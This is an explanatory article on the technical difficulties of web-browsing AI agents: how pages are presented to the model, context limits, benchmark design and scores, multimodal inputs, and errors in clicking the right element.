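# Why web tasks are hard for AI agents and hard to evaluate: page perception, multi-step interaction and long context

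## How a web agent works and what it is given to read

A web agent is a language model, plus supporting software, that completes tasks by operating a web browser. A person types a request such as "buy wireless headphones for under 50 dollars", and the agent opens pages, fills in boxes and presses buttons until it finishes or gives up. Commercial versions are recent. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) lists Anthropic's tools for letting its Claude models control a desktop and browser (October 2024), Perplexity's Comet browser (July 2025) and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas (October 2025).

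Designers built the web for people who can see, hear and use a mouse, and language models have trouble with it for three reasons. A page mixes text with images, sound and video, and important information may appear in only one of these. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so an early mistake can ruin every later step. The pages and the record of past steps must also fit in the model's limited context window. These problems make web agents hard to test too, because test designers must decide what to show the agent, how long to let it run and what counts as success.

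### Three turns of the loop

Nearly all web agents run as a loop. As *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the agent carries out an action, receives the current page, and repeats these steps until it judges the task complete. The information it receives about the page at each step is called an observation. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the observations, carries out the actions and manages the agent's memory. The model reads what the harness sends and writes back a line of text naming an action, but never interacts with the browser directly.

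Take the headphones, at an imaginary shop where the user has already logged in. The harness opens the home page and sends the model the instruction plus a description of the page, which includes this line:

`[164] textbox 'Search'`

The model replies with `type [164] [wireless headphones]`. The harness finds the element it had numbered 164, types the words into it and presses Enter, which completes one turn.

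The shop loads a page of results and the harness describes it afresh:

`[612] link 'Aria Wireless Headphones'`
`[615] StaticText '$64.00'`
`[631] link 'Tempo Wireless Headphones'`
`[634] StaticText '$42.50'`

The model has to connect each price with the right product, notice that the Aria pair costs too much, and answer `click [631]`.

On the third turn the agent reads the product page, which contains `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'`, and replies `click [1757]`. The harness presses the button and sends the updated page. The agent can tell only from this page whether the click worked. The cart may now hold one item, or a box may have popped up asking for a colour. If the item is in the cart, the agent goes on to the checkout, which takes a few more turns, and ends with a `stop` action. If the checkout adds nine dollars for delivery, the total rises above 50 dollars, and the agent must decide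 whether the user's limit included delivery, a question that did not arise on the results page.

A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, and a task's horizon is the number of steps it needs. *A Survey of WebAgents* (Ning, Liang and colleagues, 2025) splits each turn into perception, planning and reasoning, and execution. Execution includes grounding, which means turning an intended action ("press the cart button") into an operation on the right element or point of the page. Grounding is easy in the example because the harness supplies the numbers, but not every agent gets them.

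### One button in four forms

A page reaches the browser as HTML, code made of nested tags. The browser uses it to build the DOM (Document Object Model), a live tree with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text on the page. Software can write this tree out again as HTML. The browser then derives a shorter tree from the DOM, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and other assistive software. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties for each object in this tree: a name, a description, a role (button, list, navigation bar) and a state, such as whether a checkbox is ticked.

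A harness can give the model any of these, or a screenshot of the page. Here is the cart button in each form, with invented but typical HTML and coordinates.

| Form | What the model receives | How it can name the button |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | `<div class="box-tocart"><button type="submit" title="Add to Cart" class="action primary"><span>Add to Cart</span></button></div>` | By an identifier that the harness adds to the tag |
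| Accessibility tree | `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'` | `click [1757]` |
| Plain screenshot | A coloured rectangle with "Add to Cart" on it, somewhere in a picture of the page | By position, such as `click (912, 540)` |
| Set-of-Mark | The same picture, with a box drawn round the rectangle and the number 17 beside it | `click [17]` |

Real HTML can be harder to read than the example in the table. Vardanyan shows a real form with a text box for "Total Weight (kg)" whose markup runs to more than 100 lines, mostly wrappers, styling hooks and decoration. The accessibility tree has two entries for the same field, a heading and a text box with the reference number 39. To fill in the field, the agent only has to send the text with that number.

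Set-of-Mark began as a way of labelling photographs for GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used model that could take in images. The model could describe a scene well but could hardly give accurate coordinates for an object in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*, used software to divide an image into regions, printed a number or letter on each region, and let the model answer with the mark. Web pages don't need that software because the browser already has the position of each element. Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *VisualWebArena*, therefore used a script inside the page to find every element a user can operate and draw a numbered box round it.

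Many agents receive a page in more than one form. The agent in *WebVoyager* (2024) got a screenshot with numbered boxes, plus the text and type of each boxed element. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) does much the same, pairing each numbered box with a line such as `[17] BUTTON Add to Cart`. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), the prompt combines a labelled screenshot with the accessibility tree and states that the tree sometimes lists more elements than the screenshot shows. The model may select the extra elements without scrolling.

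### Tokens and the context window

Tokens are the units used to measure a model's input and output. A token is often part of a word, and images use tokens too. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory and says that the model's own response counts towards the total. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text. Several of its 2026 models accept a million tokens, which would be about 2,500 pages at the same rate.

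Enomoto and colleagues cite a range of 40,000 to 500,000 tokens for the HTML of a single page in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, so a context window of a million tokens might hold only two of the longest pages. The agent also needs a record of its earlier steps. In the standard arrangement, each new turn includes all the earlier ones, so the input grows with every step. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) note in *cotomi Act* that the current page and this record compete for the same token budget.

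Anthropic's documentation warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, well before the context window is full, an effect it calls "context rot". Harness developers therefore have reason to shorten what the model reads even when it would fit in the window, but doing so may remove information the task needs, such as a price.

### The formal model

Researchers usually describe this arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Enomoto and colleagues write it as $\langle S, A, O, P, R, \Omega \rangle$.

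$S$ is the set of states. A state is everything that is true of the site and the browser at one moment: the open page, the contents of the cart, the stock figures in the shop's database. $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P$ gives the state that follows when the agent acts:

$$s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, whatever route led there. "Partially observable" means that the agent never gets $s_t$ itself. It gets an observation, a member of the set $O$, which the observation function $\Omega$ produces from the state:

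$$o_t = \Omega(s_t)$$

The agent chooses by means of a policy, written $\pi$, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions given an instruction $I$, the current observation and the history of earlier observations and actions:

$$\pi(a_t \mid I, o_t, (o_0, a_0), \ldots, (o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}))$$

Finally, $R$ is the reward. In Koh and colleagues' version, it is 1 at the final step if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that puts the right headphones in the cart but doesn't check out scores 0, the same as one that never found the shop.

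The three difficulties arise at different points in this notation. The difficulty of reading pages comes from $\Omega$. The shop's state includes the colour of the headphones, but if $\Omega$ produces an accessibility tree and the colour appears only in a photograph, no policy can recover it from $o_t$. The difficulty of acting over many steps comes from $P$. A wrong click wastes a turn and also produces a different $s_{t+1}$, from which the agent must continue. The difficulty of grounding arises between $\pi$ and $P$, because $\pi$ outputs a line of text that must be converted into the operation that $P$ acts on.

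The context window limits everything to the right of the bar in the policy. Write $|x|$ for the length of $x$ in tokens and $C$ for the size of the window. An agent that keeps its whole history needs

$$|I| + |o_t| + \sum_{i<t} \left( |o_i| + |a_i| \right) + |a_t| \le C$$

and the sum gets longer at every step. (The model's written reasoning takes up room as well.) Dropping the history would solve this, if the current page always told the agent enough. It often doesn't. A product page can look exactly the same before and after the shop has recorded an order, and an agent that sees only the page might buy the headphones twice.

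Designers choose how much history the model receives, and published formulas differ on this. Ning and colleagues include past actions but leave out past observations. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent that receives the full history of both, but the baseline agents in its experiments read only the instruction, the current page and the previous action. These agents could not see a price from two pages back unless the site displayed it again.

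Enomoto, Koh and Zhou all simplify the problem by making $P$ deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same result. This is reasonable for a private copy of a shop, but in a real shop another customer may buy the last pair while the agent is reading the reviews.

### How a benchmark task is built

WebArena, a 2023 benchmark, set the pattern that many later tests follow. Zhou and colleagues looked through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories to see what people use the web for, then built working copies of four kinds of site: a shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum, a platform for sharing software code, and the back office of an online store. They added a map, an offline Wikipedia and a few tools. Testers ran everything on their own machines, which avoided the unannounced changes and anti-robot checks of live websites and let them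 reset every site to its starting condition.

A task in such a benchmark includes an instruction, a starting page and a step budget. The instruction is in ordinary language, and the designers wanted it to be too abstract to carry out in one or two actions. The user is already logged in on the starting page. The shopping account came with more than 35 past orders, so an agent could be asked, for example, when the user last bought shampoo. The step budget is the maximum number of actions per attempt. WebArena set it at 30, and its harness also stopped a run early if the agent repeated one action more than three times on the same page or produced three invalid actions in a row. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps on WorkArena.

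The last part is the success check. For a question, WebArena compares the agent's answer with a reference answer by requiring an exact match, looking for required phrases, or asking a language model whether the two mean the same thing. For a task that changes something, a small program inspects the site afterwards. For example, if the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right section and contains the right words. The links the agent followed do not affect the result. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a telephone number that the shop does not publish, and the correct response is to report that.

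A purchase is easy to check when only one product is correct. For "buy the least expensive red blanket", Koh and colleagues' program opens the latest order and looks for one product code and the word "Red". Checking is harder with a price limit, because many items could satisfy a request like "buy me a green hoodie under 10 dollars". Listing them all was not feasible, so they had a second model look at the picture of what the agent had bought. Our headphones example would raise the same problem.

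WebArena contains 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates with blanks to fill in. The best agent in the original tests used GPT-4, read the accessibility tree without any pictures, and completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the people were five computer science students who attempted only one task from each of 170 templates. They were also told to stop if a task seemed impossible, whereas GPT-4 reached 14.41% without that instruction. With it, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, and its score fell to 11.70%. Adjusting for these differences would not close a gap of more than 60 points.

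Three years later, the gap on this test has closed. Oyamada and colleagues report that their agent completes 75.7% of all 812 tasks and 80.4% of the subset that people attempted. But *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer and more varied benchmark, on which the best agents reach 62.3%.

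## What text, images, sound and video each reveal about a page

Every form of observation leaves out something about a page, and whether that matters depends on the task. WebArena's tasks don't depend on images, so an agent that read only the accessibility tree could get the best score in the original tests. But many ordinary requests require images or video, such as finding the shirt shown in a photograph, identifying the tallest bar in a chart or looking up a fact that appears halfway through a video.

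### What text leaves out

The accessibility tree contains whatever the site's developers put into words, and it covers the whole page, including the parts below the visible area. Vardanyan, who founded a browser-agent company, relies on it for this reason. An agent can find every field of a long form without scrolling and plan all its entries together.

Some pages display content that is missing from both the DOM and the accessibility tree. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva work mainly on an HTML canvas, a single element on which a program paints pixels. The browser keeps no record of the cells or shapes painted there. Many charts are painted the same way. If a bar chart like this is the only place a page shows monthly sales, an agent that reads only text can't tell a user which month had the highest. With Set-of-Mark, the model can see the bars in the screenshot, but no bar gets a number to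 click, because the script that draws the numbered boxes takes their positions from the DOM.

Icons cause a milder problem. A person recognises a magnifying glass or a dustbin at once, but if the developers didn't label the button, the tree contains only something like `[88] button ''`. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons controlling date pickers and dropdown menus, even in well-known form builders. The agent can press the button to find out what it does, but that takes an extra step and is risky if the button deletes something. Some sites also place tooltips and help text at the end of the page's code, with no reference to the field they explain. A text agent may then read "must be eight digits" after the footer and be unable to tell which field it describes.

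A text version of a page also loses the layout, along with any colours and shapes that a caption doesn't mention. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *WEBSERV* that their system, which cleans up a page's HTML before a model reads it, turns a grid of products into a flat list. An agent reading that list can still find the cheapest product, but it can't tell which one is at the end of the second row.

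Text can also contain too much. *A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) found that the accessibility trees given to desktop agents included elements not visible on the screen and listed some buttons several times under different roles. An agent may waste a turn on one of these entries.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot shows a page's colours, layout, charts and canvas content, as well as which elements lie on top of others. But an ordinary screenshot stops at the bottom of the window. If the delivery charge appears further down, the agent has to scroll to it, and it will do so only if it infers that there may be more below. A harness can capture the full length of the page instead, but if that tall image has to be shrunk to fit the model's limits, the small print becomes unreadable first.

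Small controls are hard to read as well as hard to hit. The days in a typical date picker are cells 24 pixels wide, and Vardanyan reports that vision models often confuse one with its neighbour. Numbered labels don't help much here, because with so many of them packed together they overlap and cover the dates. (What happens when the model picks the right day and the click lands on the wrong one is a problem of grounding.)

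A screenshot doesn't show the options in a closed menu. Text from the page's code may include them, but many sites create the options only after a click. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) addresses this by exploring each site before the agent attempts any task. A program clicks the elements on a page one at a time. If a click opens a new page, the program adds that page to its list of places to visit. If the click reveals new elements on the same page, the program records them as the contents of a menu. In a long list of similar items, it clicks only one, assuming the others work the same way. During a task, the agent's description of the page then includes the items in each closed menu. This suits a site that the agent will use repeatedly, but it is a lot of work for a single visit.

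Screenshots and trees don't record what happens between two observations. According to Vardanyan, people use signals such as progress bars, pulsing error fields and notification sounds to time their actions. An agent may receive no trace of a warning that appears for two seconds while the model is composing its reply.

### One consent dialog, two failures

Takeshita and colleagues describe a page on which a screenshot and a tree failed for different reasons. The task comes from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, some of them in the Chrome browser. The agent, running the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B, had to use a flight-booking site, but a privacy dialog covered the booking form and blocked it until the user dealt with the dialog.

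Given only a screenshot, the agent recognised the dialog but gave inaccurate coordinates for its buttons, so it kept clicking the wrong places until it ran out of steps. Given the accessibility tree, the agent had the name, size and position of every button, but it tried to use the booking form behind the dialog. The tree listed the contents of the dialog and the form together and didn't indicate that the dialog was on top.

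As a remedy, Takeshita and colleagues propose working out the layers in advance and putting them into the text. Their software compares the current tree with the one from the previous step. If enough of the old elements are still in place, allowing for scrolling, it treats the screen as the same one and any new elements as a possible dialog. A role such as "dialog" or "menu" raises a candidate's score, as does a button called "OK" or "Cancel". The first page of a task has no previous tree to compare, so the software looks for words such as "cookie", "consent" and "accept" close together on the screen. It immediately counts a wide strip of them along the top or bottom edge as a banner.

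When the same model received a description that set the dialog apart, it first tried to close the dialog. That was not enough, so it switched on the necessary settings and confirmed. It could then start on the flight task.

Takeshita and colleagues picked this single case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often dialogs cause failures. Their larger experiment covers 358 OSWorld tasks. The agent had two attempts at each task, with 15 steps per attempt, and success on either attempt counted. It completed 7.0% of the tasks with screenshots, 15.6% with the ordinary tree and 20.7% with the restructured one. On the 44 Chrome tasks, those rates were 4.5%, 18.2% and 25.0%, or two, eight and eleven tasks. Dialog detection doesn't account for the improvement by itself, since the full method also removes duplicates and groups elements by region. With dialog detection alone, the overall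 rate fell to 13.4%, lower than with the ordinary tree. The agent got past the dialogs but often failed at a later step.

### VisualWebArena

Koh and colleagues built VisualWebArena in 2024 because agents could avoid pictures in existing tests. It has 910 tasks on three sites: WebArena's shop and discussion forum, and a new classified ads site with about 66,000 listings. Every task requires the agent to understand something visual, and a quarter of them include one or more images in the instruction. In one task, the agent receives a photograph with the request "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." A second model then checks that the product picture in the wish list shows a green polo shirt.

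The best agent of 2024, which used Set-of-Mark, completed 16.4% of the tasks, while people completed 88.7%. *PANDO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.3% on all 910 tasks, compared with 54.0% for SGV, the strongest earlier system in its comparison.

Better visual perception explains only some of this. Most of PANDO's reported gain in success rate came from a library of rules and routines that it builds up as it works through the tasks. Wizwand's leaderboard *Visual Web Navigation on VWA-910* lists a simpler Set-of-Mark agent running GPT-5.2 at 38.4%. That score is probably a better guide than PANDO's to what newer models achieve with roughly the 2024 form of observation, although both the models and the software around them differ.

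The scores also vary considerably with the set-up. Hwang and colleagues list another system, WALT, at 52.9% with GPT-5, while *PANDO* reports 45.2% from its own run of WALT with a Claude model. Differences of a few points between systems on this benchmark therefore don't mean much. The 30-point gap between the best agent and people is large enough to be meaningful, though PANDO used a model from the Claude Opus 4 generation, and stronger models have come out since.

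Hwang and colleagues reached 48.7% with open-weight models. Their harness uses a vision model to describe the larger images on a page and adds the descriptions to the text from which the agent extracts what it needs. The agent can learn the colour of a shirt this way only if the description mentions it.

### Adding and removing pictures

Changing what a single agent observes is a more informative test of what pictures contribute than comparing scores from different agents, which can't isolate the effect of pictures because the agents differ in so many other ways. The WebVoyager study did this early on, with 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. According to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), the agent completed 44.3% of the tasks with text and 59.1% in its visual version.

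Text-only and screenshot-only agents have both since passed those first results, which seemed to clearly favor pictures. Agent-E, which reads only text, reached 73.1% on the WebVoyager benchmark, and MolmoWeb, a small model from the research institute Ai2 that works from screenshots alone, reached 78.2%. These figures don't establish which form of input is better, because different models produced them at different times on live websites that change.

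Two more recent experiments changed the observations under closer control, and their results seem to conflict.

*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six applications that companies use to manage customers, projects, equipment and support requests. It trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The first learned from recordings of successful attempts at such tasks. The second had the same training followed by reinforcement learning, in which it practised by trial and error and was rewarded for success. Each version was tested with the accessibility tree, with screenshots, and with both. The success rates are averages over the six applications.

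| Version of the model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.2% | 10.7% | 22.3% |
| Trained on recordings | 33.2% | 15.3% | 48.2% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 35.2% | 15.6% | 53.7% |

For the fully trained agent, adding screenshots to the tree raised success by 18.5 points. The largest gain came on ZenTao, a project-management application, where the agent completed 14.4% of the tasks with the tree, 19.3% with screenshots and 56.1% with both. Mo and colleagues attribute this to incomplete or inconsistent accessibility labels in old business software. The agent seems to have used the screenshots to work out what a control was for and the tree to name it reliably.

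The original model did worse with both inputs than with the tree alone. On OpenProject, another project-management application, its success rate fell from 49.3% to 23.0% when the screenshot was added. The pages and tasks were the same as for the trained versions, so the screenshots held the same information. The original model evidently couldn't use it, and the screenshots may have been a distraction. For the trained agents, part of the 18.5 points may reflect familiarity with having both inputs. EntWorld's standard observation contains both the screenshot and the tree, and if the training runs used it, the agents were not used to working with only one.

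Lu and colleagues started from much cleaner text. Their software removes invisible elements and marks everything a user can click, partly by checking whether the mouse pointer would turn into a hand, a clue people also use. They tested two Claude models on 110 WebArena tasks, once with this text alone and once with a full-page screenshot added.

| Model and input | Shop | Store back office | Code platform |
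|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 42.2% | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text and screenshot | 44.4% | 48.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, text | 40.0% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, text and screenshot | 37.8% | 65.7% | 56.7% |

The percentages are based on 45, 35 and 30 tasks on the three sites, so each change amounts to at most two tasks. Across all 110 tasks, Sonnet 4 completed one fewer and Sonnet 4.5 completed two more. Lu and colleagues conclude that the value of pictures varies with the model and the task, but the results are also consistent with pictures making no difference.

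A companion experiment, which left out the marks for clickable elements and gave every element an identifier whether or not a user could click it, had much larger effects. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 62.9% to 34.3% on the store's back office, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 36.7% to 6.7% on the code platform. Scores fell for every model on every site except for Sonnet 4.5 on the code platform, which gained a single task. The agents needed to know which things on the page look clickable, and they could get this visual information just as well from a few words in the HTML.

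This explains much of the disagreement with EntWorld. A screenshot is worth adding when it contains something that the task needs and the text lacks. The trees of the business applications had many gaps that a screenshot could fill. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the text already included the most useful visual information, and the tasks came from a benchmark that agents can complete without pictures. Training also matters, because EntWorld's gain appeared only in models trained on this kind of software. Lu and colleagues' 110 tasks were too few to reliably detect a modest benefit, although a benefit as large as EntWorld's would probably have been visible. We can't infer much from either experiment about tasks like VisualWebArena's, where the answer is in a photograph and cleaning the HTML won't reveal it.

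Many designers now combine text and images but rely mainly on text. *Structured Interaction, Visual Localization, and Robust Execution for Complex Web Tasks* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the agent that won the WebRetriever Challenge, a web-agent competition, with a pass rate of 59%. The agent works from the page's structure and uses vision only when the structure isn't enough. Vardanyan's agent does the same, partly to save time and tokens. It gets a fresh tree after every action and can request a screenshot.

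This arrangement is weak because it relies on the agent to notice that something is missing. An unlabelled button appears in the tree as a button without a name, which gives the agent a good reason to take a screenshot. In the consent-dialog case, however, the tree had a booking form with all its fields, so even an agent that could take screenshots would have had no particular reason to do so until its clicks began to fail.

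### Sound and video

Until recently, self-hosted web benchmarks included almost no sound or video. VideoWebArena, a partial exception, paired the original WebArena sites with tutorial videos from outside them. WebArena-Pro, by Kerboua and colleagues, makes recordings part of the sites. The November 2026 version has 300 tasks on 20 applications, including imitations of Slack, Spotify, YouTube, Figma and Airbnb. Of these tasks, 221 need only text and images, and 79 involve audio or video. Testers reset each application before every task, and an agent has 50 actions.

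The benchmark also avoids some of the repetition in earlier ones. WebArena's designers generated many similar tasks from templates, but here the annotators wrote each task separately. They ran an agent on every candidate and discarded those it solved on the first attempt. A second annotator then checked on the live application that the rest were possible. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than a random sample of what people ask for.

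Recordings appear in the accessibility tree as elements with an address, and the agent decides whether to open them. Kerboua and colleagues added four actions for this:

- `transcribe` takes a recording with a start and an end time and returns the words spoken in between. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, produces the transcript, which then appears in the tree as though it were part of the page.
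- `extract_frames` returns a chosen number of still images, evenly spaced over a stretch of video, for models that can read images.
- `listen` passes the sound itself to the model.
- `watch` passes the video itself, with or without its sound.

Only "omni" models, which accept audio and video directly, can use `listen` and `watch`. Other models need audio and video converted into text and stills, and each conversion loses different information. One task asks whether a video about Zener diodes, a kind of electronic component, shows any soldering. An agent running Qwen 3.6 27B first requested the transcript, which didn't mention soldering. It then requested ten frames, found a soldering iron in two of them and correctly answered yes. With only the transcript, it would probably have answered incorrectly. The frames were about 16 seconds apart, so a shorter shot of the soldering iron could have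 fallen between them.

To measure what the media actions contribute, the researchers ran three models with and without them. They report the results for all 79 audio and video tasks and for a subset of 43, which they selected afterwards by removing tasks that an agent might solve from titles, thumbnails or other details on the page. These are the success rates on the 43:

| Model | Access to media | 20 audio tasks | 23 video tasks | All 43 |
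|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 5.0% | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Transcripts and frames | 15.0% | 78.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 0.0% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Transcripts and frames | 5.0% | 52.2% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct audio and video | 10.0% | 56.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Transcripts and frames | 0.0% | 30.4% | 16.3% |

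Opus solved 6 tasks without access to the recordings and 21 with it. It may have guessed some of the 6, since some questions, like the one about soldering, have only two possible answers. Kerboua and colleagues think Gemini's one success without media was a lucky guess.

The subset matters because Opus scored higher on the full set of 79 tasks. With the media actions, it completed 57.0% of the full set: 21 of the 43 tasks in the subset and 24 of the 36 outside it. Without the actions, it still completed 15 of those 36. A benchmark may therefore label a task "video" when a careful reader of the page could complete it without playing the video.

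Nearly all of Opus's improvement came from video, where it rose from 5 tasks to 18. On audio it rose only from 1 to 3, probably because of the limits of transcripts. Much of the audio in WebArena-Pro comes from a music-streaming site, and speech recognition can at best return a song's lyrics, without the tempo, instruments or mood. One task asks the agent to recommend a rock song for someone going through a breakup, and lyrics would provide only some of the information needed to choose one.

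But the transcript can't fully explain the low scores, because Gemini received the sound itself and still completed only two of the 20 audio tasks, one more than it managed with transcripts. Current models may get little out of music even when they can hear it, or these tasks may be difficult for some other reason, and 20 tasks are too few to tell. The experiment also leaves out live sound. All four actions work on recordings that the agent can find in the tree, so it still can't hear a spoken conversation, a live stream or the chime that accompanies an error message.

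## Turning a decision into the right click

After an agent reads a page correctly and chooses the right button, it still has to click it, a step called grounding. How grounding fails depends on how the model specifies its target, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how many of an agent's failures are due to grounding errors.

### Identifiers, marks and coordinates

With identifiers, the harness keeps a table that links each number in its description of the page to an element in the DOM. If the model answers `click [1757]`, the harness looks up that element, scrolls it into view, gets its position from the browser and sends a click to its centre. The model doesn't need to know where the element is on the screen.

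An action has to name something that exists on the page. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 104 live-web tasks. The model read each page as text. When it had to write out the whole action, including the target, 34% of its actions were invalid. When it chose from a numbered list of the actions possible on the page, only 2% were. But when the model was unsure which entry was right, it tended to pick one arbitrarily. Some of the invalid actions had presumably become valid clicks on the wrong element, which are harder for a harness to detect.

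Set-of-Mark uses the same kind of table, but the model has to find the target in a picture and read the number beside it. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but gave the wrong mark. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and the model made up a number instead of answering that there was none. In the other 46%, it found the right box but connected it with the wrong label.

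With coordinates, the model answers `click (912, 540)` and the harness clicks that point, whatever is there. This works on a canvas, which has no elements to number, but without a table to check against, the harness can reject an answer only if the point is off the screen. A click that is a few pixels off may select the wrong day in a date picker or land on blank space, and the agent gets no error message in either case.

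Even if the agent names the right element, that element may not respond. If a consent dialog covers a button, a click at the button's position hits the dialog. Some harnesses check for this first and report an error, while others trigger the button through the page's code, even though a person couldn't reach it. A disabled button, such as a "Continue" button that stays grey until the user ticks a box, does nothing when clicked. In Aghzal and colleagues' experiment, 34% of actions left the page unchanged, although covered and disabled elements would account for only some of these.

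The harness must also be able to parse the model's reply. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared the steps two agents planned with the actions they performed, and found that the element matched in 82% and 90% of cases. Even when the agents chose the right element, they sometimes failed on the first attempt, and the model did not always follow the required action format.

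### Choosing an element and finding it

Zheng and colleagues made the best-known early case that grounding was holding web agents back. Their agent, SeeAct, worked in two stages. GPT-4V first looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site. The agent then had to match that description to an element, and the researchers compared three ways of doing so:

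- The model wrote down the element's text and type, and a program searched the DOM for a match.
- The model answered a multiple-choice question about candidate elements, written out as HTML text. A smaller model had picked the 50 likeliest candidates beforehand.
- The model gave the number of a mark on the screenshot.

For comparison, a person read the model's description and identified the element it meant. The tests used Mind2Web, a collection of more than 2,000 tasks that people recorded on 137 websites. With the person's help, GPT-4V got 62% to 65% of steps right, depending on the set of tasks. It got 33% to 42% right with multiple choice, 14% to 24% with marks, and 12% to 19% by searching for the element's text.

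Those large gaps shrink when whole tasks are measured. Across 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 37.8% with multiple choice and 51.1% with a person doing the grounding, so perfect grounding removed only about a fifth of the failures.

Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *From Grounding to Planning*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same collection. To test grounding alone, they gave the model the name of the element to use, so the model only had to find it on the page. Their best method, which combined the DOM with a marked screenshot, found the right element in 703 of 777 cases, or 90.4%. About half the errors came from faults in the data, such as an instruction to "click on 5" on a page with several fives.

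They then took the 703 successes and gave the model only the overall task, so it had to decide for itself which element to use next. Accuracy fell to 49% at best. To rule out the possibility that the right element was missing from the model's list, they put it there themselves and varied the length of the list:

| Elements to choose from | Right element chosen |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 70% |
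| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 58% |

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites the 86% as the accuracy of planning with perfect grounding. It doesn't mention that the model had only two elements to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. Real pages offer far more than two, so the lower rows are the better guide to how GPT-4o planned in 2024.

However, two features of the study exaggerate the contrast. Shlomov and colleagues began with 1,000 examples and discarded those in which the target had no name or shared its name with another element. This filtering was sensible for a test based on names, but it also removed the unlabelled icons and repeated buttons that make grounding hard. Mind2Web also records only one route through each task, so a different but valid next click counts as a planning error. SeeAct's results suggest how much this can matter. Its multiple-choice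 version completed 37.8% of whole tasks on live sites, but 3.3% when every step had to match the recording.

Aghzal and colleagues instead blame execution. GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks even when given high-level plans derived from experts' annotations, and two other small models completed 29.2% and 17.3%. But the plans still left many decisions to the agent. They averaged three steps, and the agent took about seven actions to carry them out. To follow the step "Set the search criteria to include Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015," for example, the agent has to decide which menus to open and in what order. Shlomov and colleagues would call most of that planning, while Aghzal and colleagues count it as execution.

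The two studies are therefore compatible. Small models struggle to turn a goal into a series of clicks, but finding an element whose name they already know is a much smaller part of the difficulty, at least when they can read the page's code. Good grounding also can't make up for a bad plan. *Prune4Web* (2025) describes an agent that was asked to show the most popular television programmes on Rotten Tomatoes and spent 25 steps in a loop because its first plan was wrong.

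### Hitting small targets

Agents that work from screenshots alone have a harder job, partly because many vision models can't take in a large image at full size. The harness or the model shrinks it first, and the harness then has to scale the answer back up. If a screenshot $W$ pixels wide shrinks to $W'$, a horizontal position $x'$ in the small picture corresponds to

$$x = x' \cdot \frac{W}{W'}$$

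on the real page, and any error in $x'$ grows by the same factor. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, give the input limits of two older models as 448 by 448 pixels for QwenVL and 1,344 by 1,344 for UGround. Take a page 1,920 pixels wide with a date picker whose days are 24 pixels across. At a width of 1,344 pixels, each day is about 17 pixels wide, and a model aiming at the centre can be off by 8. At 448 pixels, each day is less than 6 pixels wide, the model can be off by no more than 3, and the number in the cell is probably illegible anyway.

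ScreenSpot-Pro measures this kind of precision. It has 1,581 screenshots from professional desktop software and common operating systems, each with an instruction describing one target. An answer is correct if the point the model picks falls inside the target's outline. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, equivalent to a square 38 pixels across on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. None of the screenshots was made to test web browsing, but the days in that date picker are even smaller, at about 0.03% of the screen.

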